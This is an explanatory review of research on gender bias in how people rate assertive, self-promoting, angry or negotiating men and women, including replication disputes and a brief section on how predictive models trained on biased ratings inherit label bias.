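# Gender bias in the rating of assertive behaviour, and its effect on models trained on the ratings

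## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Gender bias in the rating of assertive behaviour is a difference in how people judge a man and a woman who press their own views, demands or merits in the same way. Psychologists, economists and sociologists study it mainly in the workplace, where recruiters, supervisors and colleagues turn their impressions into ratings, job offers and pay. It also matters to people who build predictive models, because many of these models learn from past ratings and can pick up any bias in them.

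Bertrand and Duflo (2016) write in *Field Experiments on Discrimination* that people may regard the same level of assertiveness as good for productivity in a man and bad for it in a woman. Assertive behaviour here means openly pressing one's own views, demands or merits. Researchers also call it dominant or agentic behaviour, though the three terms cover slightly different conduct. They usually contrast it with communal behaviour, the warm and helpful conduct stereotypically expected of women. Backlash is a social or economic penalty, such as dislike or a lost job offer, for breaking a gender stereotype.

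### A difference between two differences

The claim is that assertiveness lowers a woman's ratings more, or raises them less, than it does a man's. This is different from the simpler claim that raters give women lower marks than men, and either can be true without the other. A manager could mark all women down by the same amount, whether they are assertive or quiet. Another could rate women higher on average but still penalise only women for being assertive.

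In this invented example, raters use a seven-point scale to score four employees who differ only in sex and in how assertively they behave.

| | Unassertive | Assertive | Effect of assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Woman | 4.5 | 4.4 | −0.1 |

The interaction effect is the woman's change minus the man's change: (4.4 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 4.5) = −0.6. A negative number means that assertiveness affects the woman's rating less favourably than the man's, and a positive number means the opposite. In this example, the woman's rating falls by 0.1 and the man's rises by 0.5, so most of the interaction comes from his gain.

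In another invented case, raters dislike assertiveness in everyone and also mark women lower throughout.

| | Unassertive | Assertive | Effect of assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Woman | 4.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 |

The interaction is now (4.2 − 4.6) − (4.6 − 5.0) = 0. The woman is rated 0.4 points below the man whether both are assertive or both are unassertive, so assertiveness doesn't explain the gap. A researcher who showed raters only the assertive pair would find the same gap and could easily attribute it to the woman's assertiveness.

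The interaction is not enough on its own either, and a reader needs all four averages to know who was penalised and for what. If an unassertive man scored 4.0, an assertive man 4.6 and a woman 4.6 whether or not she was assertive, the interaction would again be −0.6, although the raters had penalised the man for being unassertive and had not penalised the woman at all.

Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. If the groups are the same size and their ratings vary equally, the standard error of this difference between differences is twice that of the overall gap between men and women in the same experiment. Estimating the interaction as precisely as that gap therefore takes four times as many ratings, and an experiment that finds no interaction may have been too small to detect one.

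### What people expect of women and what they demand

Most explanations start from gender stereotypes, which are widely shared beliefs about men and women. In *Women at Work*, a review of research on bias in employment, Heilman, Caleo and Manzi (2024) separate two kinds. Descriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how men and women usually are, such as that men take charge and women care for others. They lead raters to doubt that a woman can do a job the raters think of as masculine. Prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how men and women ought to be, and they lead raters to disapprove of a woman who acts in a way the raters think only a man should.

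These two kinds of belief can have opposite effects on ratings of assertive behaviour. If a rater merely doubts that women are forceful enough for a job, a forceful woman removes that doubt and might gain more than a man the rater already assumed to be forceful. A rater who thinks women ought not to be forceful will mark the same woman down. The claim therefore depends mainly on prescriptive stereotypes, and an experiment could find either effect, depending on which belief its task evokes.

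Alice Eagly and Steven Karau combined both kinds of belief in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (2002). They argued that a mismatch between what people expect of women and what they expect of leaders produces two forms of prejudice. The first is that people see women less favourably than men as potential leaders. The second is that people judge behaviour that fits the leader's role less favourably when it comes from a woman, which is the claim at issue here, applied to leadership.

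Because role congruity theory depends on a mismatch, the bias should shrink where people picture leaders as less masculine. *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (Koenig, Eagly and colleagues, 2011) pooled three groups of studies of how people picture leaders. In the best-known design, separate groups of participants rated men, women or leaders on a long list of traits, and the researchers correlated the averages. Ratings of leaders resembled ratings of men (a correlation of 0.62) much more than ratings of women (0.25). The masculine image had weakened over the decades, and it was weaker for leaders in education than in other fields and for middle-ranking than for high-status posts. These findings support the theory's premise about how people picture leaders, but they do not show how anyone rates an individual woman who behaves assertively.

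How strongly people object to assertiveness in women depends on the word used to describe it. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, asked 348 American students and online participants how desirable society considers various characteristics in males and females of different ages. She counted a characteristic as forbidden to one sex if its average fell below 4 on a nine-point scale and the sexes differed by more than 0.4 standard deviations. Dominance, which she described with the words "dominant, aggressive, arrogant, intimidating", met that test for adult women, with a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. Agency, which included being assertive and competitive, did not, because participants rated it 1.09 standard deviations more desirable in men but did not rate it undesirable in women.

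This result is hard to reconcile with Heilman and colleagues, who list assertiveness among the behaviours that are off limits for women, though they add that the penalties arise especially when others read it as aggression, arrogance or overconfidence. Koenig's method may explain part of the disagreement. Her participants rated "assertive" together with "achievement-oriented" and "leadership ability", so the average could have hidden a mild objection to assertiveness alone. Even taken at face value, her result is compatible with an interaction between gender and assertiveness. If people want assertiveness from men and merely tolerate it in women, a man earns credit for it that a woman does not, as in the first table above.

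Men face rules too. Koenig counted twelve characteristics that people demanded of adult men or forbade them, compared with four for adult women. People forbade weakness in men by about the same margin as they forbade dominance in women. Raters may therefore mark a man down for being quiet, as with the man rated 4.0 in the example above.

*Behind Closed Doors*, a 2026 theoretical article in *Organization Science*, argues that communal and agentic stereotypes alone don't explain the hostility that successful women meet, because people also stereotype women as warm in public and scheming in private. Observers who believe this may distrust a successful woman even if they have never seen her assert herself. If that is right, a low rating for a woman in a senior post is weak evidence of a penalty for assertiveness unless the researcher also varied how she behaved.

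### Dislike, accurate averages and mistaken beliefs

Economists define discrimination as different treatment of people who are identical except for the group they belong to, whatever the reason for it. A manager who refuses to promote an assertive woman could have any of three reasons. He may dislike having assertive women around him, which economists call taste-based discrimination. He may expect her to do less well in the post, for instance because clients will resist her, and be right about the average case, which is accurate statistical discrimination. Or he may expect the same thing and be wrong about the average case.

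Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that mistaken beliefs can easily be misread as bias. They had one group of participants answer a set of questions and asked another group, acting as employers, what they would pay to hire each person. The employers saw profiles that gave sex, age and country but no scores. They offered women less than men, but women had scored lower by a wider margin than the offers implied. An analyst who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that they were biased against men, since they paid women more than the scores justified. When the researchers asked the employers what they believed, however, they found that the employers had underestimated the gap, thinking women did only slightly worse. Once the employers learned the true averages, they changed their offers accordingly.

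The remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Correct information can change the mind of a manager who is mistaken about assertive women, but it will do little for one who dislikes them. Yet Bohren and colleagues, who reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, found that fewer than 7 per cent allowed for mistaken beliefs in the analysis, while 62 per cent tried to tell dislike from statistical reasoning.

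The three causes also affect one another. Bertrand and Duflo point out that prejudice can shape beliefs, since an employer who avoids a group learns little about it. Beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If women stay quiet because they expect a penalty for speaking up, an employer who thinks women lack drive will see his opinion confirmed.

### Kinds of study

In a vignette or video experiment, participants read about or watch a person and then rate them. The researcher randomly assigns whether that person is a man or a woman and whether they behave assertively. This produces ratings for all four combinations, so the researcher can calculate the interaction between gender and assertiveness directly. However, participants are judging a stranger, usually with nothing at stake.

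A field experiment makes the comparison in ordinary life, among people who have something to lose and generally do not know they are being studied. Bertrand and Duflo describe one by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman (1995), who trained 38 testers to bargain from the same script and sent them to 153 car dealerships around Chicago. The dealers quoted white men lower prices than white women. That is good evidence of unequal treatment, but because every tester bargained in the same way, the experiment filled only one column of the table. It cannot show whether women would have fared relatively better by bargaining less hard.

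In a correspondence experiment, a type of field experiment, the researcher sends employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one trait, such as the sex implied by the name, and counts the replies. This shows how the name affects employers' responses, but not why. It can test the interaction between sex and assertiveness only if the applications also differ in how assertively the applicant writes or what they claim for themselves.

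Some studies analyse existing ratings, reviews or pay data from real organisations. These records cover many people and decisions with real consequences, but analysts cannot hold behaviour constant. Employers see things about workers that the records omit, and if these differ between men and women, a gap in ratings may reflect them rather than the worker's sex. Adding control variables does not always help, because discrimination may already have influenced things like a worker's industry or education. Assertiveness is especially difficult to study this way because a review that calls a woman aggressive records the reviewer's reaction, and she may or may not have acted differently from a colleague whom the same reviewer called confident.

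Researchers disagree about how well vignettes predict real decisions. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in an online survey, and 480 completed it. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by seven percentage points in the field but made no difference in the survey. Having dropped out of university lowered it by five points in the survey, with no significant difference in the field. Forster and Neugebauer concluded that vignettes are unsuited to studying hiring.

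Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, replied that the two experiments were too different to compare. The survey used other names and photographs and a wider range of school grades, and only 8 per cent of its profiles matched the field applications on grades, social background and education. He added that field experiments have faults too, since a name also suggests age, class and religion. His objections weaken the sweeping conclusion more than they weaken the underlying warning that an employer who treats two names alike in a survey may not do so when hiring. The dispute concerned ethnicity and education, so it leaves open how well vignettes about assertive women predict what happens to such women at work.

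### From ratings to labels

Biased evaluations can affect predictive models because evaluations are used as training data. A predictive model learns from past cases to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, note that hiring and admissions rarely offer a direct measure of an applicant's quality, so developers commonly use past human evaluations instead. Let Y be the true quality that the evaluator should measure, and Y' the recorded rating. Label bias is a systematic gap between Y' and Y that differs between groups. Suppose that the assertive man and the assertive woman in the first table both deserve a 5.0. His label is then correct and hers is 0.6 too low, and a model trained on many such cases may learn to score the same conduct lower in a woman, provided it can distinguish the sexes.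 If both deserve a 4.4, her label is correct and his is 0.6 too high. The ratings are the same in either case and Y is not recorded, so we cannot tell from the data which case is true.

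## Experiments on dominant and self-promoting men and women

### The Heidi and Howard Roizen exercise

Many students first learn of the claim through a classroom exercise about Heidi Roizen, a venture capitalist in Silicon Valley. Kathleen McGinn and Nicole Tempest wrote a Harvard Business School teaching case about her career. Frank Flynn, a professor of organisational behaviour, gave one section of a class the original case and another section a copy that changed her first name to Howard. Before class, the students rated their impressions of Roizen online.

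Flynn's description of the results appears in *Gender-Related Material in the New Core Curriculum* (2007), a letter by a Stanford colleague, Joanne Martin. The students thought Heidi just as competent and effective as Howard, but they liked her less and were less willing to hire or work with her. The more assertive they thought Heidi was, the more harshly they judged her, but Flynn saw no such pattern for Howard.

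Flynn appears never to have published the exercise as a study. Meers and Strober (2009), in *Skills to trump a stacked deck*, say that he ran it at Columbia Business School in 2006 with Cameron Anderson of New York University. They cite the two men's working paper, "Too Tough, Too Soon", which was then under review at a journal. The date is uncertain, since Flynn wrote in January 2007 that he had done the study "a couple years ago", and a magazine excerpt in NYU Stern's *Prof. Susan Stehlik's undergraduate class experiment on gender and leadership is highlighted* places it at New York University in 2003. None of these accounts includes the number of students, their average ratings of Heidi and Howard or any measure of uncertainty, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or whether chance could explain it.

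The design was also weak. Each class section read only one version, so any other difference between the two groups of students could be mistaken for an effect of the name. The versions differed in more than the name, because Heidi had been a cheerleader at school and Howard a football player. Everyone read about the same forceful person, but calculating an interaction requires an unassertive man and woman as well. Flynn's finding about how assertive the students thought Heidi was comes closer to testing for one, but the students supplied those scores themselves, and someone who disliked her for another reason may have called her aggressive as a result.

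In 2013 CNN repeated the exercise with Susan Stehlik's undergraduates at New York University, using the names Kathryn and Martin. According to NYU Stern, the students liked Kathryn slightly more than Martin (8 versus 7.6) but trusted her less (6.4 versus 7.8). They also preferred to work for her, according to a CNN excerpt in NYU Stern's *Prof. Susan Stehlik leads an undergrad class in an exercise on leadership*. As a television demonstration, this carries no more weight than the original exercise, but anyone who cites the original result as proof should also mention this one.

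### Self-promoting job applicants

In *Self-Promotion as a Risk Factor for Women* (1998), the psychologist Laurie Rudman studied how people react to men and women who talk up their own merits in an interview setting. Rudman and Glick summarise her findings in *Prescriptive Gender Stereotypes and Backlash Toward Agentic Women* (2001). Raters judged self-promoting women to be as competent as self-promoting men, but socially deficient compared with men who presented themselves identically, and this could keep the women from being hired. Female raters reacted at least as negatively as male raters. Raters liked modest women but did not think them competent enough to hire.

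Rudman and Peter Glick suspected that the penalty depended on what the employer asked for. They recruited 179 Rutgers University students, 109 of them women, to help assess an applicant for computer lab manager. Each student watched a video of either a man or a woman answering interview questions confidently, with both citing the same past achievements. Each student also read an essay on the applicant's philosophy of life. In one version, the applicant divided people into winners and losers and wanted to be in charge. In the other, the applicant valued being connected to people and helping them. Rudman and Glick called the first applicant agentic and the second androgynous, meaning both agentic and communal.

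They also varied the job description. In one version, the applicant had to be technically skilled, ambitious, independent and able to work under pressure. In the other, the applicant also had to be helpful, listen closely to clients and notice what beginners needed. The students then scored the applicant from 1 to 5 on competence, social skills and hireability. The hireability score combined three questions about the chances of an interview and a job offer. The average hireability scores were as follows.

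| | Technical job, helpful essay | Technical job, competitive essay | Job also asking for niceness, helpful essay | Job also asking for niceness, competitive essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3.22 | 3.11 | 3.43 | 3.52 |
| Woman | 2.98 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.84 |

The students rated the competitive woman 0.68 points less hireable than the competitive man when the job required niceness. Without that requirement, they rated her slightly higher, though chance could easily explain the difference.

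Rudman and Glick argue that the second job description made an impression of the woman's character count as a job qualification. The students rated the competitive woman lower than the competitive man on social skills in both jobs, although only the gap in the second job was statistically significant. A rater who found her cold had no obvious reason to count it against her for the purely technical job, but could reject her on those grounds once the employer had listed helpfulness and listening as requirements. Competence did not explain the difference, since the man and the woman both averaged 4.19 on it in the second job. Rudman and Glick found this ironic, because companies were adding such requirements to move towards a more inclusive style of management.

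An analysis of the ratings of competitive applicants for the second job fits this account. When Rudman and Glick controlled for the social skills ratings, the link between the applicant's sex and hireability fell by more than half, from −0.36 to −0.16 in standardised units. However, the same students gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so a student who had already decided against a woman may have marked down her social skills to match.

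The students also took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how quickly they sorted male or female names together with words about independence or cooperation. Among those who rated the competitive woman for the second job, the students who more readily linked women with cooperation gave her lower marks for social skills (a correlation of −0.49). Their stated beliefs about men and women hardly predicted these marks. That would help explain why female raters penalise assertive women too, although the correlation comes from only 27 people.

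The experiment is weaker evidence for the interaction effect than it appears. In the job that required niceness, swapping the helpful essay for the competitive one lowered the woman's hireability by 0.23 and raised the man's by 0.09, an interaction of −0.32. Given the spread of scores and the group sizes, the standard error is about 0.36, so an interaction of that size could easily arise by chance. In the technical job the interaction was +0.48, in the woman's favour, and just as uncertain. Rudman and Glick tested the interaction directly for social skills and found it was not significant. They emphasised that the gap between the man and the woman was significant for competitive applicants and not for helpful ones, but this does not mean the two gaps differed significantly from each other. They did find that the employer's requirements changed how the competitive woman fared against the competitive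 man.

The helpful essay removed the wish to be in charge and added concern for others at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which change protected the woman. Rudman and Glick concluded that raters object to dominance in women but accept competence in women who also show warmth.

### Restoring the appearance of warmth

Madeline Heilman and Tyler Okimoto looked at warmth more directly in *Why Are Women Penalized for Success at Male Tasks?* (2007). They proposed that people who hear of a woman's success in a masculine job infer that she lacks communal qualities, even when told nothing about her manner. Participants liked a successful female manager less than a similarly described man and found her less desirable as a boss. The penalty disappeared when the description mentioned that she was a supportive wife and mother, according to the summary by Bosak, Kulich and colleagues in *Be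 an Advocate for Others, Unless You Are a Man* (2018).

This supports Rudman and Glick's view that raters are reacting to a supposed lack of warmth. A fact about the woman's home life does not make her less forceful at work, so if it removes the penalty, forcefulness alone cannot have been the cause. But the woman in these descriptions was successful, which is different from being assertive, so the experiment is evidence about assertive behaviour only if people infer a lack of warmth from both. It also suggests that a woman might have to mention her family in a job interview to be liked as much as a man who does not mention his.

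### What the pooled experiments found

Results from single experiments with a couple of dozen people in each group are erratic, so Williams and Tiedens (2016) combined many such experiments in *The subtle suspension of backlash*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of separate studies). They included studies in which people evaluated someone behaving dominantly, even if the studies were not designed to investigate gender.

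The results are values of d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. This makes studies with different rating scales comparable. By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative d here means that dominance hurt women relative to men, and k is the number of results pooled.

| Outcome | d | k |
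|---|---|---|
| Likability, all forms of dominance | −0.19 | 63 |
| Likability, explicit dominance such as direct demands | −0.28 | |
| Likability, implicit dominance such as eye contact | 0.03 | |
| Hireability and similar outcomes | −0.58 | 20 |
| Competence | 0.02 | 31 |

The overall effect is 0.19 standard deviations for likability and 0.58 for hireability. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, these come to about a quarter of a point and four-fifths of a point. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the higher-rated group would outscore one from the lower-rated group about 55 times in 100 on likability and about 66 times in 100 on hireability. The average likability penalty is therefore hard to see in any one case, but the hireability penalty would matter a great deal to a woman applying for jobs.

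Williams and Tiedens had predicted the contrast between explicit and implicit dominance. They reasoned that people object to a woman's behaviour only if they recognise it as contrary to the stereotype, and a steady gaze is easier to overlook than a demand. The results for competence agree with Rudman's. Raters seem to accept that a dominant woman can do the job but still like her less.

The hiring figure is harder to interpret. The effect on hiring is three times as large as the effect on liking, but it should be no larger if raters rejected dominant women only because they disliked them. The two averages come from partly different sets of studies, and the hiring studies may have used blunter forms of dominance. Raters may also have had reasons for rejecting dominant women that a likability scale does not measure.

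Publication bias could be another reason. Journals have tended to prefer significant results, and researchers often don't submit the rest, so an average of published studies can exaggerate an effect. The risk is greatest when studies are small. With 22 people in each group, roughly what Rudman and Glick had, the difference between two groups must be about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.3, most of the published studies of that size would be ones in which chance had at least doubled it.

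The likability figure is partly protected from this because Williams and Tiedens included articles by researchers who were not studying gender, and who had little reason to withhold an article that found no difference between men and women. The hireability figure rests on only 20 results, and researchers who measure hiring are more likely to have been looking for backlash. It is therefore safer to treat −0.58 as an upper estimate of the penalty for dominant women than as the typical penalty.

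The pooled figures also bear on the interaction effect only so far as the underlying studies included men and women who were not dominant.

### A replication with nearly 2,000 participants

*Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) repeated a 2012 experiment by Robert Livingston and colleagues. It was a registered report, a format that avoids publication bias because the journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results.

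Livingston and colleagues asked participants to judge a leader who behaved either dominantly or supportively towards an employee. Dominant behaviour lowered the status of White women but did not affect that of Black women, which suggested that the stereotype that women should not be dominant applied mainly to White women. Some later studies instead found that Black women in politics faced the strongest backlash, and others, on anger, found that race made no difference.

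FORRT's *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records an earlier failed replication from a collection of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023. The 2026 study recruited 1,996 adults online, about eleven times as many people as Rudman and Glick had. In that study, Black women, White women and men all lost status for behaving dominantly.

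The result removes the main experimental support for the idea that Black women are exempt from the penalty. It also makes the wider claim of a double standard harder to defend, because a penalty that men also face is not in itself evidence of one. People may lower their opinion of a domineering boss by the same amount whether the boss is a man or a woman, in which case the interaction between gender and behaviour would be zero.

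This does not show that the interaction is always zero. Women can lose more status than men even when both lose some, and only comparing the two losses can show whether they do. The experiment also measured status, whereas the pooled studies found their effects in liking and hiring. Ordering a subordinate about is also different from promoting oneself at an interview, where the employer has invited applicants to list their merits and a man can expect some credit for doing so. The finding that dominance can lower women's status still holds, and it now extends to Black women.

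### Penalties for men who put others first

If people demand assertiveness from men, we would expect them to penalise men who don't show it. Earlier experiments that Bosak and colleagues review found signs of this. Raters penalised modest male job applicants. They also gave men who asked for family leave more penalties and fewer rewards than women who asked for it, because the request made the men seem less agentic.

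Bosak and colleagues recruited professionals for their own experiment because most earlier studies had used students. Their 149 participants were nearly all Irish, and about 60 per cent were human resources managers, managers of staff or organisational psychologists. Each read an application for promotion to management consultant from either Mary or Michael Murphy. Extracts from a performance review described the candidate as a strong negotiator who won the highest bonuses and pay rises and was excellent at promotion. In one version the candidate did this for personal gain, and in the other for the team.

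The participants rated the candidate on several seven-point scales. Two questions measured how willing they were to penalize the candidate by recommending that the company let them go at the next round of cuts or encourage them to work elsewhere. Higher scores on these questions are worse for the candidate.

| Average penalty | Advocates for the team | Advocates for self |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 2.51 | 2.12 |
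| Woman | 2.00 | 2.38 |

The interaction was statistically significant. Moving from team advocacy to self-advocacy raised the woman's penalty by 0.38 and lowered the man's by 0.39, a difference of 0.77 to her disadvantage. The interaction does not clearly show backlash against self-promoting women, because the participants did not penalise the self-promoting woman significantly more than the self-promoting man, and they liked her slightly better. The clearest gap was between the two team advocates, where the man received the higher penalty. All four average penalties were low, so few participants wanted to get rid of anyone.

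The participants also saw the man who advocated for his team as less agentic than the woman who did the same. Male participants rated him less competent than her (4.95 against 5.95), while female participants rated the two about equally. Bosak and colleagues concluded that raters penalised a man for advocating for others because they saw it as a lack of drive, and then as a lack of ability.

They were surprised to find so little backlash against the self-promoting woman and offered two explanations. People may react more strongly to watching an assertive woman than to reading about one, and most earlier studies had used recordings or live encounters. Professionals trained in fair hiring may also correct for a bias that students do not notice. Separately, the experiment may have been too small. The self-promoting woman's penalty exceeded the man's by a d of 0.25, which is larger than the average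 likability effect in the meta-analysis, but with about 37 people in each group, the difference could have been due to chance.

### More credit for the same leadership

In some settings women gain more than men from taking charge. The World Economic Forum's *Do women get more credit for leadership?* describes a study in which Klodiana Lanaj and John Hollenbeck followed 181 American MBA students, about 72 per cent of them men, who spent their first year in teams of five. After about six weeks, the students rated how often their teammates organised the team's work, dealt with outsiders on its behalf and attended to other members' feelings. About four months later, they rated how far each teammate had emerged as a leader.

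Women who scored high on organising and on dealing with outsiders got more credit as leaders than men with the same scores. Lanaj and Hollenbeck think teammates notice such behaviour more in women because they do not expect it from them. Descriptive stereotypes would predict this gain when a woman removes a doubt about her ability to lead. Lanaj also stressed that these women were acting for the team, and that the extra credit might not make up for the resentment women often face when they promote themselves.

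The study did not assign behaviour at random, and it treated behaviour as the same when teammates gave it the same score. If the students expected women to organise less, they might have scored a woman highly for work they would have thought ordinary in a man, or noticed her efforts more readily. The study also did not test whether teammates liked these women less, so it does not rule out a likability penalty.

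These students also knew one another well, unlike participants who judge a stranger on video. Flynn and his colleagues tested whether familiarity matters by having students rate their classmates. Meers and Strober report that students who barely knew a classmate found assertive men more hireable and assertive women less so. Students who knew each other better found both assertive men and assertive women more hireable. That evidence comes from the same working paper as the Roizen exercise and deserves the same caution. If it holds, the bias would do most harm at a first interview and fade among colleagues who have worked together for a while.

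## Experiments on anger and on asking for more pay

Showing anger and asking for a higher salary are both ways of pressing a demand at work. Researchers have studied each in a separate series of experiments, and others have recently repeated both series with larger samples.

### Angry candidates in job interviews

The experiments on anger began with men. Larissa Tiedens (2001) showed 91 business students a video of a male job applicant recalling a bad experience in his last job. According to *Anger at work* (Porat and Levy Paluck, 2024), students who heard him say he had felt angry thought him more competent, and deserving of more status and pay, than those who heard him say he had felt sad. They also liked him less and were less willing to hire him. Many psychologists concluded from this and similar work that showing anger makes people look competent and gains them status.

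In *Can an angry woman get ahead?*, Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann (2008) reported three experiments testing whether a woman who showed anger would get the same reward as a man. Participants watched actors playing job candidates, then judged the candidates' competence, how much status they deserved and what salary to pay them.

In the first experiment, 69 people watched a man or a woman describe losing an important account and feeling angry or sad about it. They gave the angry man more status than the sad man, and the angry woman less than the sad woman, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, also called *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?*. The comparison with sadness doesn't show whether anger helped the man or sadness hurt him.

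The second experiment compared anger with no emotion instead of sadness, and made each candidate either a trainee or a chief executive. The 180 participants gave an angry woman less status than a calm one at both ranks. They also awarded calm female trainees higher salaries than angry female chief executives.

Brescoll and Uhlmann thought the gender gap came from how people explain anger. Participants tended to put a woman's anger down to her character, for instance by calling her out of control, and a man's down to his circumstances. So in the third experiment, with 133 participants, some of the angry candidates gave an outside reason for their anger. Angry women who gave such a reason received much the same status and salary as angry men, while those who gave no reason received significantly less.

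Raters did not penalise the woman who explained her anger, even though she was just as angry as the woman who did not. This suggests that they were punishing a trait they had inferred from the anger, rather than the anger itself. Heilman and Okimoto's experiments on successful women suggest the same, because there too an extra fact about the woman removed the penalty.

All three experiments were small, with about 17 people per video in the first and 22 in the others, so their significant results probably overstate the effect.

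*Anger Reduces Women's Ability to Influence Others*, in Pacific Standard, describes a mock-jury experiment with a similar result. Participants learned that they were in the majority and then faced a lone juror who disagreed. They began to doubt their own opinion when that juror was an angry man, but became more confident in it when the juror was an angry woman. Male and female participants reacted alike.

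### Retests of the anger penalty

Later studies of the question have produced three different results. *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* (Marshburn and colleagues, 2020) found the penalty again. Participants gave angry women less status than angry men or sad women, regardless of the women's race and even when they judged the women highly competent.

*Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger During the Era of #MeToo* (McCormick-Huhn and Shields, 2021) found the reverse in four studies with 1,095 participants. In the first, 234 American students saw an illustrated story about a White man or a White woman who learned that their project had gone to someone else and complained angrily on the phone. The students rated the woman's anger 0.36 standard deviations more appropriate than the man's. In later studies, participants also rated angry Black women more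 favourably than angry White men.

McCormick-Huhn and Shields expected to confirm the 2008 result. They collected their data in early 2018, when the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment filled the news and many journalists were presenting women's anger as justified. They suspected this had changed people's reactions, and in later studies they found that the ratings depended on how closely participants followed the news and whether they believed women had fewer opportunities at work. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it only after the first result surprised them. The first study also had no calm characters for comparison, so it cannot show how anger affected either rating.

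Roni Porat and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a much larger retest, with 3,852 people in four experiments. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They first set out to extend the finding that anger raises status, but changed course when they could not reproduce it.

In the second experiment, 1,411 people read about a meeting in which someone broke the rules by opening a laptop. A colleague called John or Amanda responded with anger, sadness or no emotion. Participants rated this colleague on 11-point scales. The averages below combine the ratings for John and Amanda.

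| | Angry | Sad | No emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status deserved | 6.24 | 7.03 | 6.92 |
| Competence | 6.99 | 7.72 | 7.93 |
| Warmth | 5.02 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| Self-control | 5.48 | 7.41 | 8.27 |

Anger lowered every rating but did not change the salary that participants would pay. The results were similar for Amanda and John, as they had been for the angry man and woman in the first experiment, which had 803 participants. Porat and Levy Paluck used the job interview from the earlier studies in their third and fourth experiments, and participants again penalised both sexes for anger.

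They also suggest why the older belief seemed right. In the first experiment, participants assumed that the angry colleague already held a higher position than the sad one, but thought the angry colleague deserved less status. People may notice that bosses get away with losing their temper, but not want to promote anyone for doing so.

These results are strong evidence against an effect as large as the one Brescoll and Uhlmann reported. In Porat and Levy Paluck's simulations, 50 people, the smallest sample they tried, were enough to detect the 2008 interaction. Their experiments had about 200 people or more per group. With samples of that size, they would usually detect an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations but often miss one of 0.2, so a small double standard could still exist.

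The scenario may also have hidden a gender gap. Participants saw what had provoked Amanda, and in Brescoll and Uhlmann's third experiment an outside reason for anger closed the gap. The third new experiment also gave the candidate a colleague to blame. Only in the fourth was the anger directed at circumstances, as in the original videos. This objection does not explain why the other half of the 2008 result failed to replicate, however, since a man with a good reason to be angry should have gained status and John lost it.

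Uhlmann has returned to the subject with a large group of co-authors. *Who respects an angry woman?* (Tierney, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues, 2025) is a crowdsourced re-examination of how gender and displays of emotion affect status.

The claim that men gain from anger now looks weaker than the claim that women lose by it. Even Porat and Levy Paluck found that angry women lose status, though they disagree with Brescoll and Uhlmann about whether angry men do too. The strength of the anger may also matter, since Porat and Levy Paluck cite research in which mild anger raised status and intense anger did not. Results for angry supervisors also conflict. *Dimensions of Leader Anger Expression Unveiled* (2020) notes that women were rated above men in one earlier study and below them in another.

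### How evaluators treat people who ask for more

Studies of pay negotiation address three separate questions: whether evaluators penalise a woman more than a man for asking, whether women expect them to, and whether that expectation leads women to ask for less. Evidence on one does not settle the others, because women could fear a penalty that has since disappeared or face one they did not expect.

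In the first two experiments of *Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations* (2007), by Hannah Riley Bowles, Linda Babcock and Lei Lai, participants read about job candidates who either tried to negotiate higher pay or did not. Participants were less willing to work with candidates who negotiated, and the drop was larger when the candidate was a woman. Because the experiments included men and women who had not negotiated, this is direct evidence of an interaction between gender and negotiating.

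In the third experiment, which used videos, male evaluators penalised women more than men for negotiating, while female evaluators penalised both by similar amounts. The evaluators who resisted working with female negotiators saw them as demanding and not very nice, much as Rudman and Glick's students had marked down the social skills of a competitive woman.

Bowles and colleagues measured a social penalty for negotiating. A woman can lose a manager's goodwill by asking for more pay and still get more money, so their results do not show that asking leaves women worse off overall.

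HCAMag's *Why people prefer negotiating with women, according to research* covers a June 2026 paper led by Charlotte Townsend of Cornell University. The paper drew on more than 2,000 negotiations in five studies, and its results suggest that people prefer to negotiate with women. This does not contradict the 2007 result. People might like dealing with women partly because they expect them to push less hard, and might resent women who do push hard. To test that, researchers would have to vary how much each side demands.

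### Whether women expect a penalty and act on it

In their fourth experiment, Bowles and colleagues put participants in the candidate's place. Women were less inclined than men to negotiate with a male evaluator, and their greater nervousness accounted for the difference. With a female evaluator, men and women were equally inclined to negotiate. The women were thus most reluctant with male evaluators, who in the third experiment had penalised women in particular for negotiating, although female evaluators had penalised negotiators too.

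Emily Amanatullah and Michael Morris (2010) tested how fear of backlash relates to behaviour in a salary negotiation. According to Columbia Business School's account of the research, participants thought they were bargaining with another person over starting pay, but their opponent was a computer program. Some negotiated for themselves and others for someone else. Amanatullah and Morris reasoned that women would have less to fear when negotiating for someone else, because pressing hard for another person fits the stereotype of a caring woman. As they predicted, women asked for less than men when negotiating for themselves but not when negotiating for someone else, and expected backlash accounted for the pattern.

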